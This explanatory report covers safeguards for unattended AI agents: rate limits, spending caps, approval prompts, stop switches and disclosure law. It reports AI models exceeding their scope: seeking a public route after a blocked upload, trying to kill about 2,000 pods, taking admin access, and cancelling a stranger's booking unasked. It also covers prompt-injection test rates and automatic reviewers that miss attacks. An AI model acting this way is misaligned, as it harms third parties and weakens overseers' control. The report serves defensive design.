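If a limit of 100 comments a day resets at midnight, an agent could make 200 comments in little more than an hour, 100 just before midnight and 100 just after. A bucket that holds 10 permits and refills at 90 a day avoids this, because it allows at most 100 comments in any 24 hours.

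### Two agents that answer each other

Suppose the gardening agent answers a question about blight, and the person who asked has an agent that thanks everyone who helps. Each agent's checklist includes answering every reply. Both wake every half hour and write one comment per visit, so the thread grows by 96 comments a day.

| Limit | What happens to this thread |
|---|---|
| 20-second cooldown | Nothing, because each agent's comments are 30 minutes apart |
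| 100 comments a day per agent | Nothing, because each agent writes 48 |
| Check for duplicate text | Little, because a model usually words its thanks differently each time |
| Three replies per agent per thread | The exchange ends after six comments, in under 90 minutes |

If new replies woke the agents immediately, the cooldown would slow them down and the daily limit would stop them after about half an hour, but they would start again the next day. Only the limit per thread ends the exchange permanently, and it requires the harness to save the count between runs. A limit on each pair of agents would also stop them from continuing in a new thread.

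*Agents of Chaos* describes such a loop, which the researchers created on purpose. They told two agents, Ash and Flux, to respond to each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. The exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. Flux also set up a recurring job, with no end date, to check for new messages from Ash. The person who gave the instruction didn't own the agents, but the owner paid for the loop.

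Ash and Flux's loop used fewer than 100,000 tokens in nine days, which is OpenClaw's estimate for a single scheduled run with a full conversation history. The loop would never have reached a spending cap loose enough for ordinary work.

A limit on speed would probably have missed them too. OpenClaw's *Bot loop protection* describes a guard for chat services that allows two bots 20 messages in 60 seconds, counting both directions together. If they exceed that, the harness ignores messages between them for the next 60 seconds. The guard acts only if the bots take less than about three seconds per reply. Two agents that take five seconds each would exchange 12 messages a minute, or 17,280 a day, without triggering it. An owner can choose a stricter setting, but the documentation states that exchanges below the limit can continue.

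When the guard acts, the harness drops the messages instead of holding them for later, which ends a simple chain of replies. But the dropped messages can stay visible in the conversation, so an agent on a timer might find one at its next check and start replying again.

OpenClaw has firmer limits for agents that it connects itself. A group discussion stops after four rounds or 32 turns, whichever comes first. According to a copy of OpenClaw's documentation on Hugging Face, an exchange between two agents in direct contact is limited to five reply turns, and either agent can end it earlier with a fixed phrase. Because these limits apply to the number of turns rather than their speed, they stop slow loops as well as fast ones.

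On Moltbook, *Interaction Theater* (2026) found an agent that had commented 1,002 times on a single post. When an agent commented on a post, it did so more than once in 19.7 percent of cases. Some of those agents may have been answering follow-up questions, so a limit of one comment per thread would be too strict. But only 5 percent of all comments were replies to other comments, which suggests a limit of three or four would interrupt few real conversations.

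### Limits on a single run

OpenClaw's strictest limits on a run apply to scheduled scripts, which can use the agent's tools without starting a conversation with the model. According to OpenClaw, a script may make 50 tool calls by default and 200 at most, and may run for 300 seconds by default and 900 at most. The documented options for ordinary model-run jobs let an owner restrict which tools the agent may use but not how many calls it makes, so the main limit on those jobs is their time limit.

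When a script runs out of tool calls, the run counts as failed and the scheduler tries again after the usual delays. If each attempt fails quickly, the script can run five times in the first hour and make 250 tool calls instead of 50. OpenClaw also discards any progress the failed script meant to save, so a retry could post the same comments again. An owner who wants to limit a day's activity therefore needs a daily cap as well as a cap per run.

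OpenClaw also limits retries and failure alerts. If the provider or model changes during a run, it retries at most twice. It retries one-off jobs after temporary errors but disables them immediately after permanent ones. According to langcraft-flux's account of the code, the owner gets an alert after two failures in a row and at most one alert an hour after that.

OpenClaw can also detect a model that keeps making the same tool call. In the July 2026 documentation, the thresholds are 10, 20 and 30 repeats, but the detector is off by default. A May version of OpenClaw's *loop detection* explains that the strongest models rarely need it, and that the harness counts repeats only within one run so that a new run doesn't inherit an old count. Resetting the count is sensible for a legitimate check that makes the same call every half hour. However, an agent that runs every half hour and makes the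 same useless call nine times per run would make it 432 times a day without reaching the first threshold.

### Spending limits

A spending limit works best if the software checks it before each model call. If it checks afterwards, the call that exceeds the limit has already cost money, and several runs at the same time can exceed it together.

*Bounded Autonomy* (2026) describes a gateway that sits between the agent and the model and keeps an account for each part of a task. Before each call, the gateway estimates how many tokens it will use, and afterwards it records the actual number. Text that a tool returns also counts once it becomes part of the model's next input. For the limit to hold strictly, the estimate has to cover the longest answer the model is allowed to give, and the gateway has to reserve that amount until the call finishes.

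Suppose the gardening agent has 250,000 tokens a day, and someone accidentally switches it from using a fresh session to sending the full conversation history. Each check then takes about 100,000 tokens, so the gateway allows two checks and refuses the third. At the price in Notebookcheck's example, the mistake costs about $1.25 instead of the $30 that a full day of these checks would cost. But if the allowance renews at midnight, the agent will stop by one in the morning, and the owner will hear nothing more until the next day unless the harness sends an alert.

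Tight limits can also stop useful work. *Aegis* (2025) gave agents 20 turns and 20,000 tokens per task, after checking that every task could be done within those limits. Running out of turns or tokens still accounted for 45 percent of the failures in a set of retail tasks and 83 percent in a set of customer-records tasks. The agents wasted much of their allowance. One tool returned more than 200 records at a time, and agents repeatedly fetched the same kind of information. An owner whose agent keeps hitting its limit should therefore check what the agent's tools return before raising the limit.

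### What platforms enforce

Besides its limits on comments and on agents in their first day, Moltbook limited API requests to about 100 a minute, according to *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform*. That limit protects the servers more than the readers, since it allows about 144,000 requests a day.

Platforms built for people have set much higher posting limits than Moltbook's 100 comments a day. In 2024, X's help pages listed a limit of 2,400 posts a day per account, with smaller limits for each half hour. Few people would reach that number, but a program could reach it every day.

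A platform's rate limits don't limit what an agent spends. Wilson and colleagues report that after their agents reached Moltbook's limits, scheduled sessions kept starting without producing any visible output. Their checklist asked for comments on three posts every 20 minutes, or 216 comments a day, while Moltbook's limit from January was 100. If that limit still applied, an agent that followed every step would have used up its comments in about 11 hours. The harness should therefore skip runs after a refusal until the limit resets.

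A platform may also fail to enforce its published limit, as happened with the four comment-farming accounts on Moltbook. An owner who relies on a platform's rules to restrain an agent should first check that the platform enforces them, for example that it blocks the 101st comment when the limit is 100.

### Why a cap on each agent doesn't cap the total

An agent that visits every half hour and posts once each time makes 48 posts a day. An owner with 88 agents, the average in Moltbook's leaked records, could make 4,224 posts a day without any agent exceeding that rate.

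The same applies to the whole platform. If 206,839 agents, about the number Moltbook listed as verified in June, each commented once every half hour, they would write about 9.9 million comments a day, with each agent staying below half of the 100-comment limit. In two days they would exceed the 14.3 million comments that Moltbook reported for its first two months.

The comments would also be spread unevenly. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) found that 0.49 percent of Moltbook's posts held about 62 percent of all comments, and that the largest thread had 113,707. Even if every agent were limited to three comments per thread, about 38,000 agents could produce a thread of that size. To protect a person whose post becomes popular among agents, the platform has to limit the thread itself, for example by slowing or closing it to agents after a few hundred comments.

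### Caps per owner

A cap per owner makes all of an owner's agents share one allowance, so registering more agents doesn't raise the owner's limit. It works only if the platform can identify each agent's owner. On Moltbook, most agents had no verified owner, and a person could create several X accounts to claim more than one allowance. A platform could give all unverified agents a very low limit, but this would also restrict newcomers who haven't finished the setup.

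Some legitimate users run many agents. Wilson and colleagues had thirteen, and a shared limit of 200 comments a day would have left each with about 15. The platform could let researchers and companies apply for a higher limit, but someone would have to read the applications, and small groups are likely to wait longest. One faulty agent can also use up a shared limit, so each agent still needs its own smaller cap.

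### Caps per recipient

A cap per recipient limits how many messages an agent can send one person. For example, the cap might allow one unrequested message and no more until the person replies. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code similarly limits messages between its own sessions. After a rapid burst, the receiving session's inbox rejects further messages.

The limit has to be at the receiving end to cover many senders at once. If a thousand agents each send one email, no sender has broken a rule, but the recipient has a thousand emails. However, an attacker can use up a total limit with junk and block a message that matters. Giving known contacts a separate allowance reduces that risk. Urgent alerts, such as a second warning about a failing server, also need an exception that the recipient has agreed to in advance.

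A limit on new recipients would have been more effective against the AI Village emails than a cap per recipient. A cap per recipient would have done little, because the agents caused most of the annoyance by writing to many people once each, and Rob Pike's complaint was about a single message. If the whole group had been limited to emailing five strangers a day, the agents would have reached at most five people on the first day instead of sending at least 35 emails, and the lack of replies would have been visible before they had written to many more. Sage eventually banned emailing strangers altogether.

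### How to choose the numbers

Most of the limits in use are based on engineering judgement. OpenClaw's documentation gives defaults of 50 tool calls and 20 messages a minute, but no test results showing that these work better than limits half or twice as high. No study has tested limits per thread, per owner or per recipient on unattended agents.

Most measurements of the effects of platform limits come from Moltbook, where other changes at the same time make the results hard to interpret. For example, Zerhoudi and colleagues suggest that the arrival of many new agents a few days after the comment limit began hid any effect it had. The drawbacks of tight limits are better documented, because *Aegis* measured them on tasks known to be solvable.

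A working daily cap limits how many replies an agent can post, but how much harm it prevents and how much useful work it blocks are unknown and depend on the job. An owner can estimate the blocked work by running the agent for a week with its replies saved as drafts. If the agent writes nine worthwhile replies on its busiest day, a cap of 12 would leave some room for an unusual day, and a faulty agent could post at most three more replies in a day than it needed on that busiest day.

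## Which actions need a person, and which can be left to the model?

A person should give approval before an agent does something it can't undo, contacts a stranger directly, or speaks for its owner. The model can handle most other actions within limits that the harness enforces. Approval is a limited safeguard because people who get many requests soon stop reading them, and nobody may be available to answer during an unattended run. An owner should therefore require approval only for a few important actions and use other controls for the rest.

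### Sorting one agent's actions

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sorts actions by whether the agent can undo them and how much damage a mistake would do. The software first blocks anything a rule forbids, then allows anything a rule marks as low-risk, and sends the rest to a person. An action nobody anticipated therefore goes to a person instead of running automatically.

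When an agent deals with people, a third test is whether it would be speaking in its owner's name. Jack Luo's dating profile was easy to delete and had no matches, but it described him in a way he didn't recognise. The table applies all three tests to the gardening agent.

| Action | Can the agent undo it? | Who is affected? | Does it speak for the owner? | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
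| Reading a thread | Mostly, but the text can stay in memory | The owner | No | The model |
| Drafting a reply | Yes | Nobody yet | No | The model |
| Voting | Usually | Other readers, slightly | Slightly | The model, under a daily cap |
| Replying to a stranger | Only until someone reads it | The stranger and other readers | Yes | A person at first, then the model for routine questions |
| Sending a private message | No | The recipient | Yes | A person |
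| Opening an account | Only in part, since the site may keep the details | The owner and anyone who sees the profile | Yes | A person |

An owner can't usefully approve every page the agent reads. The danger in reading is that the agent saves a false claim to long-term memory, so the owner should limit what it may save. One vote hardly matters, but thousands can change what other people see. A cap on votes works better than asking the owner to approve each one, which would use up their attention on the least important thing the agent does.

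Replies to strangers are harder to leave to the model because deleting bad advice doesn't help someone who has already sprayed their tomatoes with the wrong product. The owner could review every reply for a few weeks, then let the agent answer routine questions alone but still hold for approval any reply that names a person or continues an argument.

But the harness has to distinguish such replies from harmless ones, which use the same tool. The attack on Scott Shambaugh was a blog post by an agent whose owner had told it to blog, so a rule based only on which tool an agent uses would have allowed it.

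In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) built a classifier that sorts tools by their everyday consequences, such as spending money, deleting something or sending a message. It reads a tool's name, description and input format, but not the content of each call. In a simulation, a rule banning one kind of action missed 14 percent of the tools it should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4 percent of the others. The test included many deliberately ambiguous tools, so the error rate in ordinary use may be lower. A forum agent needs only a few tools, so its owner can sort them by hand.

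Only the recipient sees a private message, so no other reader can correct it. Moltbook's approval rule for private conversations is sensible, but it covers only the first message.

Opening an account needs a person's approval because it adds to what the agent can do on every later run. It also commits the owner to a site's terms and creates another password to protect. An agent should rarely need a new account, so approving each one is a small burden.

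### What OpenClaw permits by default

A tool allowlist names the tools a job may use, and the harness refuses all others. In OpenClaw, the default depends on who created the job. According to OpenClaw, a job that an agent creates can use only the tools the agent had when it created the job, and the agent can't add more later. A job that the owner creates has no such restriction unless the owner lists the permitted tools.

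The rule for agents stops an agent from using the scheduler to give itself new powers, but it doesn't reduce the powers the agent already has. If an agent with access to email, files and the command line creates a nightly forum check, the check can have the same access, although it needs none of it to answer questions about tomatoes.

The default for owners is riskier, because someone setting up a simple reminder is unlikely to think about its tools. OpenClaw also has jobs that run a fixed command without a model. Only an administrator can create these, but the approval settings for agents don't apply to them.

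An allowlist can also be much broader than it looks. If an owner permits curl, a common program for sending web requests, so that the agent can read Moltbook, the agent can also post there unless the rule limits what curl may send. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 43 percent of active command-line users had rules that let the company's coding agent run any program written in a language such as Python, which allows the agent to do almost anything the computer can do.

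OpenClaw's approval prompts cover commands that the agent runs on the owner's computer. In May 2026 the prompts were off by default, according to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*. The project calls this setting "YOLO mode". OpenClaw's *Safer Than YOLO* introduced an optional alternative but left the default unchanged.

Under the alternative, called auto mode, a command runs immediately if it matches the owner's allowlist. Otherwise, a second model reviews it and may allow it to run once if the risk is low. If the reviewer is unsure or doesn't respond in time, the request goes to a person. The published list of what the reviewer receives includes the command, the folder it would run in and some technical details, but not the owner's request. The reviewer can therefore judge whether a command looks dangerous, but probably not whether the owner wanted it.

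TechSpot (2026) confirms that The Register's criticism of the sandbox default was accurate for version 2026.8.1, but the default was not new. OpenClaw's *Sandboxing*, a documentation page from April, already describes the sandbox as optional and explains that tools run directly on the owner's computer without it. If an owner kept both defaults, the model's commands therefore ran on the computer without a person checking them or a sandbox containing them.

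A sandbox would protect the owner's files, but it does little for the people on a forum, since the agent has to reach them to do its job. Thoughtworks' *So, you want to run OpenClaw?* argues that no sandbox removes this trade-off. It uses Willison's term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of untrusted input, sensitive data and external communication. A forum agent needs untrusted input and external communication, so the owner can only remove the sensitive data, for example by running the agent on a separate machine with no access to email.

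Thoughtworks also recommends limiting which web addresses the agent can reach. If the gardening agent could reach only the forum, hidden instructions couldn't make it send a password to another site, but they could still make it post the password in a thread.

### Approval when nobody is there

When a command in a scheduled job needs approval, OpenClaw sends a request to the owner's connected apps and the run waits for an answer. If no approver is reachable, OpenClaw blocks the command by default, according to its June documentation. Blocking is the right default for anything public, because a late answer about tomato blight does less harm than a bad one. However, it also means that an agent can get nothing done overnight. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes the same problem with frequent approvals, which prevent a user from starting a large task and walking away.

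An approval that arrives hours later can also be out of date. For some runs, OpenClaw ties a one-time approval to the exact command, folder and session, and rejects the run if the command has changed since the request. This prevents an agent from getting approval for one reply and posting another. The thread can still change while the approval is pending, so the job should reread it before posting.

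The owner can approve a command once or choose "Always allow", which creates a standing grant that later runs of that job can use without further approval. The owner can list and revoke these grants, and a stricter setting requires approval every time, even where a grant exists. Standing grants suit actions that have the same effect each time, such as fetching the list of new posts, but not posting, because the owner would be approving text that doesn't exist yet. A grant can also outlast the reason for it. TechSpot reports that one-time approvals in OpenClaw 2.0 expire when the job's behaviour changes, and a similar expiry would make sense for standing grants.

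Refusing a request may not stop an agent either, because it may find another way to do the same thing. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which draws on interviews with software practitioners and a survey, raises the question of what "deny" means in such cases. In a case Anthropic describes from its own offices, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, but an automatic check blocked the attempt. Similarly, a forum agent whose public reply is blocked could send the text as a private message. For a refusal to work, the owner also has to block the other tools that could achieve the same result.

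### Drafts, logs and a switch that stops everything

A draft queue separates writing from sending. The agent leaves its reply in the queue and ends the run, and the owner reads the queue when it suits them. Unlike pausing the run, this doesn't leave a half-finished task waiting all night. But the owner may be tempted to approve everything at once when the queue is long, and old drafts may answer questions that no longer need a reply. Deleting unsent drafts after a day or two would help with both problems.

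Reviewing a log afterwards is enough for votes and changes to memory, which the owner can reverse, but too late for a message that somebody has read. Owners also don't always read logs. Both interviewees and survey participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described giving up on reviewing what their agents had done because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information. The paper recommends that vendors show important actions, any unexpected behaviour and the resources the agent accessed.

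For the gardening agent, a useful daily log might list every text it published, every new person it contacted and every change to its memory, but not the hundreds of pages it opened. The harness should write this log, because an agent's own report can omit its mistakes. The owner also has to check it often enough. OpenClaw keeps its run history for seven days, so someone who looks once a month would miss most of it.

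Stopping an agent is harder than ending its current run, because the timer will start another one. To stop everything, the owner has to do four things:

- end the current run;
- disable all scheduled jobs and event triggers, including any that the agent created;
- stop background programs, which can keep running without the model, as in *Agents of Chaos*;
- revoke the agent's keys and log it out of its accounts.

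In an emergency, it is often best to do the last step first. It takes effect at the platform, so it works even if the owner can't reach the computer, and it stops jobs that the owner has forgotten. Closing the laptop is a poor substitute, because a catch-up run may start as soon as the owner opens it to investigate.

An owner can avoid having to run to the computer, as Summer Yue did, by testing the stop switch from a phone before first leaving the agent alone. After pressing it, the owner can wait longer than one timer interval to check that nothing starts.

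### Do people read what they approve?

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, up from the 93 percent that Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* discusses. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users approve by reflex. But we can't infer this from the approval rate alone, because a perfectly careful reviewer would also approve 97 percent of requests if that many were harmless.

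Anthropic tested how often people refuse dangerous commands. Through a research vendor, it paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked the same commands in 937 cases (89 percent).

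Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue can't be the main reason they approved dangerous commands, because about five out of six testers approved the dangerous command even when they had seen few prompts.

The testers caught only six commands that the automatic reviewer missed, so using both would have raised the detection rate from 89.0 to just 89.6 percent.

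The gap may be smaller in ordinary use. Anthropic sells the automatic reviewer and published the results when it made auto mode the default for most of its customers. The testers also worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer at work. But even if the detection rate were three times the reported 13.6 percent, it would still be poor.

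Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, using a model to grade them. In manually approved sessions, 6.3 percent contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent in auto mode. The comparison covers only flagged sessions, so it doesn't show how often harm occurred overall. The two groups of users may also have been doing different work.

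Other evidence on fatigue comes from people who review agent-written code. In *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), reviewers approved more of this code over time and commented on it 28 percent less. They might have approved more because the code improved, but the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut back most on comments. The paper argues that reviewers who had merely become more confident would have kept inspecting the code as closely.

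Is that inference safe? A reviewer who finds fewer mistakes also has less to comment on, so the drop in comments fits both explanations.

A follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), found that the approval rate rose gradually. The wording of the comments did not get worse, so the reviewers who still commented may have been reading as carefully as before.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. Missing or inadequate review by the user contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the agent's actions were approved automatically, often because the user had turned off approval prompts to avoid hundreds of them per session. In 31 cases, the prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do. For example, a user who approves a command to run a script also approves whatever the script contains.

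People also supervise agents differently as they gain experience. Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy found that new Claude Code users approved everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. The interruption rate also rose with experience, from 5 to about 9 percent, according to jc-aiwiki. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes this as a shift from approving each step to stepping in when something looks unusual.

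That may be a better use of a person's attention, but it requires the person to be watching, and a forum agent's owner can't interrupt a reply that goes out while they're asleep. The median stretch of work in the study lasted 45 seconds, and even the longest were around 45 minutes, so the results describe people sitting near their agents.

### Fewer prompts, or better ones?

The argument against frequent approval prompts is that each harmless request makes people more likely to approve the next one without reading it. Prompts can then be worse than none, because the owner feels protected and the record shows human approval of a request nobody read. Defenders of approval reply that this is a reason not to ask about everything, and that people would read a few requests about important actions.

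If the gardening agent checks the forum 48 times a day, opens nine threads and posts nine replies, asking a person to approve every tool call would produce 66 requests. Asking only about replies would produce nine, well below the 50 at which Anthropic's testers had almost stopped refusing anything.

Yan's experiment is a partial test of this reply. In August 2026, 113 people who didn't work in software supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or posting publicly that the user was travelling. One group decided on every action themselves. A second group had a model that allowed safe actions and passed the rest to them. The third group set a rule in advance for each of four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never".

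| Group | Requests per person | Unrequested actions blocked | Approved the public post when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 20.6% |
| A model chose what to ask about | 10.0 | 53.9% | 29.5% |
| Set rules in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% | 48.4% |

For the second group, the model flagged all seven unrequested actions for review and only three others, which is close to ideal. Being asked less often saved these participants time, but they blocked no more of the unrequested actions than people who were asked about every action.

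The rules did worst, mainly because people avoided deciding in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control.

The experiment was short and put nothing real at risk, and 18 requests are probably too few to cause much fatigue. Yan also added people to the third group after the initial random assignment. Some approvals may have been sensible. For example, nearly everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. This counted as overreach because nobody had asked for it, but many travellers would be glad of the call.

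Reducing the number of prompts is worthwhile, but it doesn't guarantee good decisions, because each prompt also has to show what will happen. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts should show whether the user could recover from a mistake. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans they see, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. The higher rate suggests that they read the plans, though they may reject some merely because they prefer another approach. A forum reply is also easier to judge than a shell command, because the owner can see exactly what a stranger will read.

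Owners should set firm rules for cases where they already know the answer. An owner who never wants the agent to open accounts or discuss their travel plans should choose "never" rather than "ask", because "ask" postpones the decision to a time when they may be busy.

### What developers ask of a model acting alone

The model's own conduct matters most where no control applies. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents on how their models should behave, including when they work unsupervised. The companies revise these documents, so this report gives the date of each version it describes.

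The September 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec limits an agent to a scope of autonomy agreed with the user or developer. The scope covers which smaller goals the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when it should stop to ask. It also needs a shutdown timer, a measurable limit such as hours or money spent, after which the agent stops unless someone renews the scope. A recurring check with no end date fits this rule poorly. An owner could follow the rule by giving each job an expiry date, so that a forgotten agent eventually stops.

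The Model Spec tells the model to weigh the possible harm from side effects against the value of the task, prefer reversible steps, and record what it changed. The model should warn the user or ask a question when the harm this might prevent outweighs the interruption.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude (January 2026) says that waiting for a person can waste a lot of time on a long task. Claude should look for ways to avoid this, such as sending a question and continuing with other work, or making choices that a person can easily reverse later. Before a destructive action, however, a pause is most likely to be worth the delay. If Claude notices that nobody seems to know a process is still running, it may bring the work to an orderly close. It may also report that it can't do a task as specified, which the constitution says is better than getting around a safeguard.

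These norms sometimes conflict with the harness. OpenClaw's unattended run contract discourages questions, while both documents call for the model to ask before some actions. A model that is unsure about a reply can comply with all three by not posting it and telling the owner why.

### How well do models comply?

Most of the evidence comes from incidents and from security tests that weren't designed to evaluate either document. Anthropic's internal cases are useful because they involve ordinary work. Besides the attempt to publish a report, Claude tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 pods, the units in which the company's servers run programs, and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. In another case, someone asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control. An automatic check stopped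 all three. The cases show that written norms didn't prevent Claude from seriously exceeding its scope, though they don't show how often it does so.

OpenClaw agents have also overstepped while trying to help their owners. In August, Willison recorded a case in which an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 was helping its owner get into a gym class. It tested a flaw in the booking system by cancelling a stranger's place on the waiting list, and told its owner only afterwards.

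Models sometimes stop by themselves. AI Agent Economy's *Claude Code Auto Mode* reports that in Anthropic's autonomy study, Claude Code paused for clarification about twice as often as people interrupted it. That is encouraging, but a count of pauses doesn't show whether the model paused before the actions that mattered. On an unattended run, nobody would be there to answer its questions.

Models also differ in how well they follow their owner's wishes when somebody else tries to redirect them. Anthropic commissioned a test in which Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios with hidden instructions, ten times each. With the extra safeguards off, the attacks succeeded in an average of 0.09 percent of attempts against Anthropic's latest models and 19.03 percent against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. With each company's automatic reviewer on, the rates were zero and 5.83 percent. OpenAI has since updated its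 reviewer, and the test didn't include the protections in both companies' browser extensions.

All 720 attacks failed, but they aimed at clear harms such as stealing data or money. In a separate exercise, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted harmful actions into records of real coding work, and Anthropic's reviewer still missed 7 percent of them after improvements. Neither test covered an agent that writes something unkind about a person or contacts someone who would rather be left alone. An automatic reviewer that looks for destructive commands is unlikely to block a polite, unwanted email, so the owner still needs a draft queue or a firm rule for that kind of action.

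## Must an agent disclose what it is, and who answers for what it posts?

In the European Union, suppliers must design agents to tell people they are dealing with AI, but a person who runs an agent privately usually has no such duty. California puts a narrower duty on the person who uses a bot, and China's July 2026 rules target companies that offer human-like companions. The law is much less clear about who must compensate a person harmed by an unattended agent. No court seems to have decided a case about a post that a personal agent published by itself.

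### The European duty to disclose

Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design any AI system intended to interact directly with people so that those people learn they are interacting with AI, unless this is already obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant person. Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems* reproduces the article as amended.

The disclosure duty has applied since 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus took effect. It postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains, but kept the August date for disclosure. Among the transparency duties, it allowed extra time only for a separate duty to mark AI-generated content in a form that software can detect. Providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December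 to comply with the marking duty, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover.

The Act doesn't mention agents, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) cover them in detail. If a provider can't tell in advance whether its agent will interact with people, it should build the agent to identify itself wherever such contact is reasonably likely. A single reply to a stranger counts as an interaction, and the guidelines list AI bots on social networks as an example. A notice in the terms of service or hidden in a file's metadata is not enough. On the gardening forum, the agent could comply by starting its first reply to each person with a plain statement that it is an AI agent.

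The guidelines also call for an agent to disclose the person it is acting for. Scott Shambaugh's case suggests that this may matter more than disclosing that the agent is AI, since he could tell that MJ Rathbun was an AI agent but didn't know whose. However, Article 50(1) requires only that people know they are interacting with AI. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Lexgo's *AI & Transparency series*, by lawyers at the firm Stibbe, points out that the guidelines also go beyond the Act by covering any agent capable of interacting with people, while the Act covers systems "intended" to do so.

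The duty to disclose that an agent is an AI matters much less on Moltbook than on an ordinary forum, where people expect to be talking to other people. Humans can read Moltbook's posts but not answer them, so they aren't really interacting with the agents, and the site's premise makes it obvious that the authors are supposed to be AI.

### Is an individual owner covered?

The disclosure duty applies to providers, not deployers, the Act's term for those who use a system under their own authority. Someone who uses an agent for purely personal purposes isn't even a deployer, so the gardening agent's owner has no duty to disclose anything under Article 50 as long as the agent is a hobby. If the owner regularly earned money from it, for example by recommending their own seeds, the use would be professional and the owner would count as a deployer.

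An owner who uses an agent professionally must label AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, which include public health and consumer safety. Advice on pesticides might qualify. The owner can skip the label if a person has reviewed the text and somebody holds editorial responsibility for it, but the European Commission defines review as a deliberate examination of the substance by someone with relevant knowledge. A post that goes out unattended, or that the owner approves without examining it, doesn't meet that standard.

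Approval can also affect the provider's duty. The European Commission treats an exchange as human if a person properly reviews a reply and sends it as their own side of the conversation, but not if someone merely could have stepped in.

The provider of a commercial agent such as Meta's Muse is plainly the company. It is unclear who OpenClaw's provider is, or whether it has one. Free software gets no general exemption from Article 50, and a supplier can count as a provider without charging for its product. But the guidelines exempt suppliers of open-source components that aren't themselves AI systems, and OpenClaw might count as a component because it comes without a model. The Act also applies to systems supplied in the course of a commercial activity, and a foundation that gives away code could dispute that it is engaged in one. The component argument seems weaker, because OpenClaw works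 as a complete assistant once its owner connects a model.

The owner might instead count as the provider. The definition includes individuals who develop an AI system and put it into service under their own name, and the exclusion for personal use covers only the duties of deployers. Editing a persona file is probably too small a change to make someone a provider, since the guidelines' example is a company that modifies a system with new training data. It is less clear whether a hobbyist who writes an agent from scratch and releases it on a forum is a provider.

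### California and China

California's bot disclosure law, passed in 2018 and in effect since July 2019, holds the person who uses a bot responsible, with no exception for individuals or open-source software. It forbids using a bot to mislead someone in California about its artificial identity, but only if the user intends to deceive that person about the content of the communication in order to sell something or influence a vote. A person who clearly discloses that the account is a bot is not liable under the law.

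The gardening agent's owner would therefore not have to disclose that it is an agent, because giving free advice about tomatoes isn't selling or campaigning. The size of the forum makes no difference, since the law covers any public-facing website, application or social network. If the agent pretended to be a person without being told to, and the owner had not looked at it for a week, it would also be hard to prove that the owner intended to mislead anyone.

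China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. The draft that the country's internet regulator published in December 2025 covered services that simulate a human personality and engage the public emotionally. It required providers to make clear that users were dealing with AI and to remind them after two hours of continuous use. These rules would be unlikely to apply to the owner of an agent that answers gardening questions, because the owner isn't offering that kind of service.

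A different Chinese rule is more relevant to that owner. Since September 2025, it has required people who publish AI-generated content on an online platform to declare that the content is AI-generated and to use the platform's labelling function. Of the rules described here, this one comes closest to requiring an ordinary owner to disclose that an agent wrote their posts.

### What the platforms demand

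Moltbook's original terms made agents responsible for the content they posted and owners responsible for monitoring and managing them. Holding agents responsible had no practical effect, since an agent has no money to pay damages and cannot be sued. Moltbook rewrote the terms days after Meta bought the forum in March 2026. According to Digital Today, the new version states that agents have no legal rights and that users must take full responsibility for what their agents do. AIChief's *Moltbook's New AI Rules* quotes the terms as holding users "solely responsible" for their agents, "whether they act autonomously or otherwise", and regardless of intent.

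These terms are a contract between Moltbook and its users. They may help Moltbook if an owner sues it, but they can't take away the rights of an outsider harmed by a post, because that person never agreed to the terms. They also depend on Moltbook knowing who the owner is, and most of its agents have no verified owner.

Platforms built for people control automation more directly. X's automation rules, as they stood in 2025, held account holders responsible for anything a connected program did. An AI bot needed X's written approval before replying to people, and X provided a label that linked an automated account to the person running it. An OpenClaw agent that answered strangers on X without approval would have broken those rules.

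Reddit has long allowed bots, but in late 2025 it began requiring developers to get approval before using its API. Individual communities add their own rules. In 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich wanted to test whether AI-written comments changed people's minds, so they posted some in a debating community that banned undisclosed AI content. Reddit banned their accounts and threatened legal action. An agent's owner therefore has to check the rules of each community the agent might enter, and an agent that chooses its own communities can break a rule its owner has never seen.

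### A false post that nobody checked

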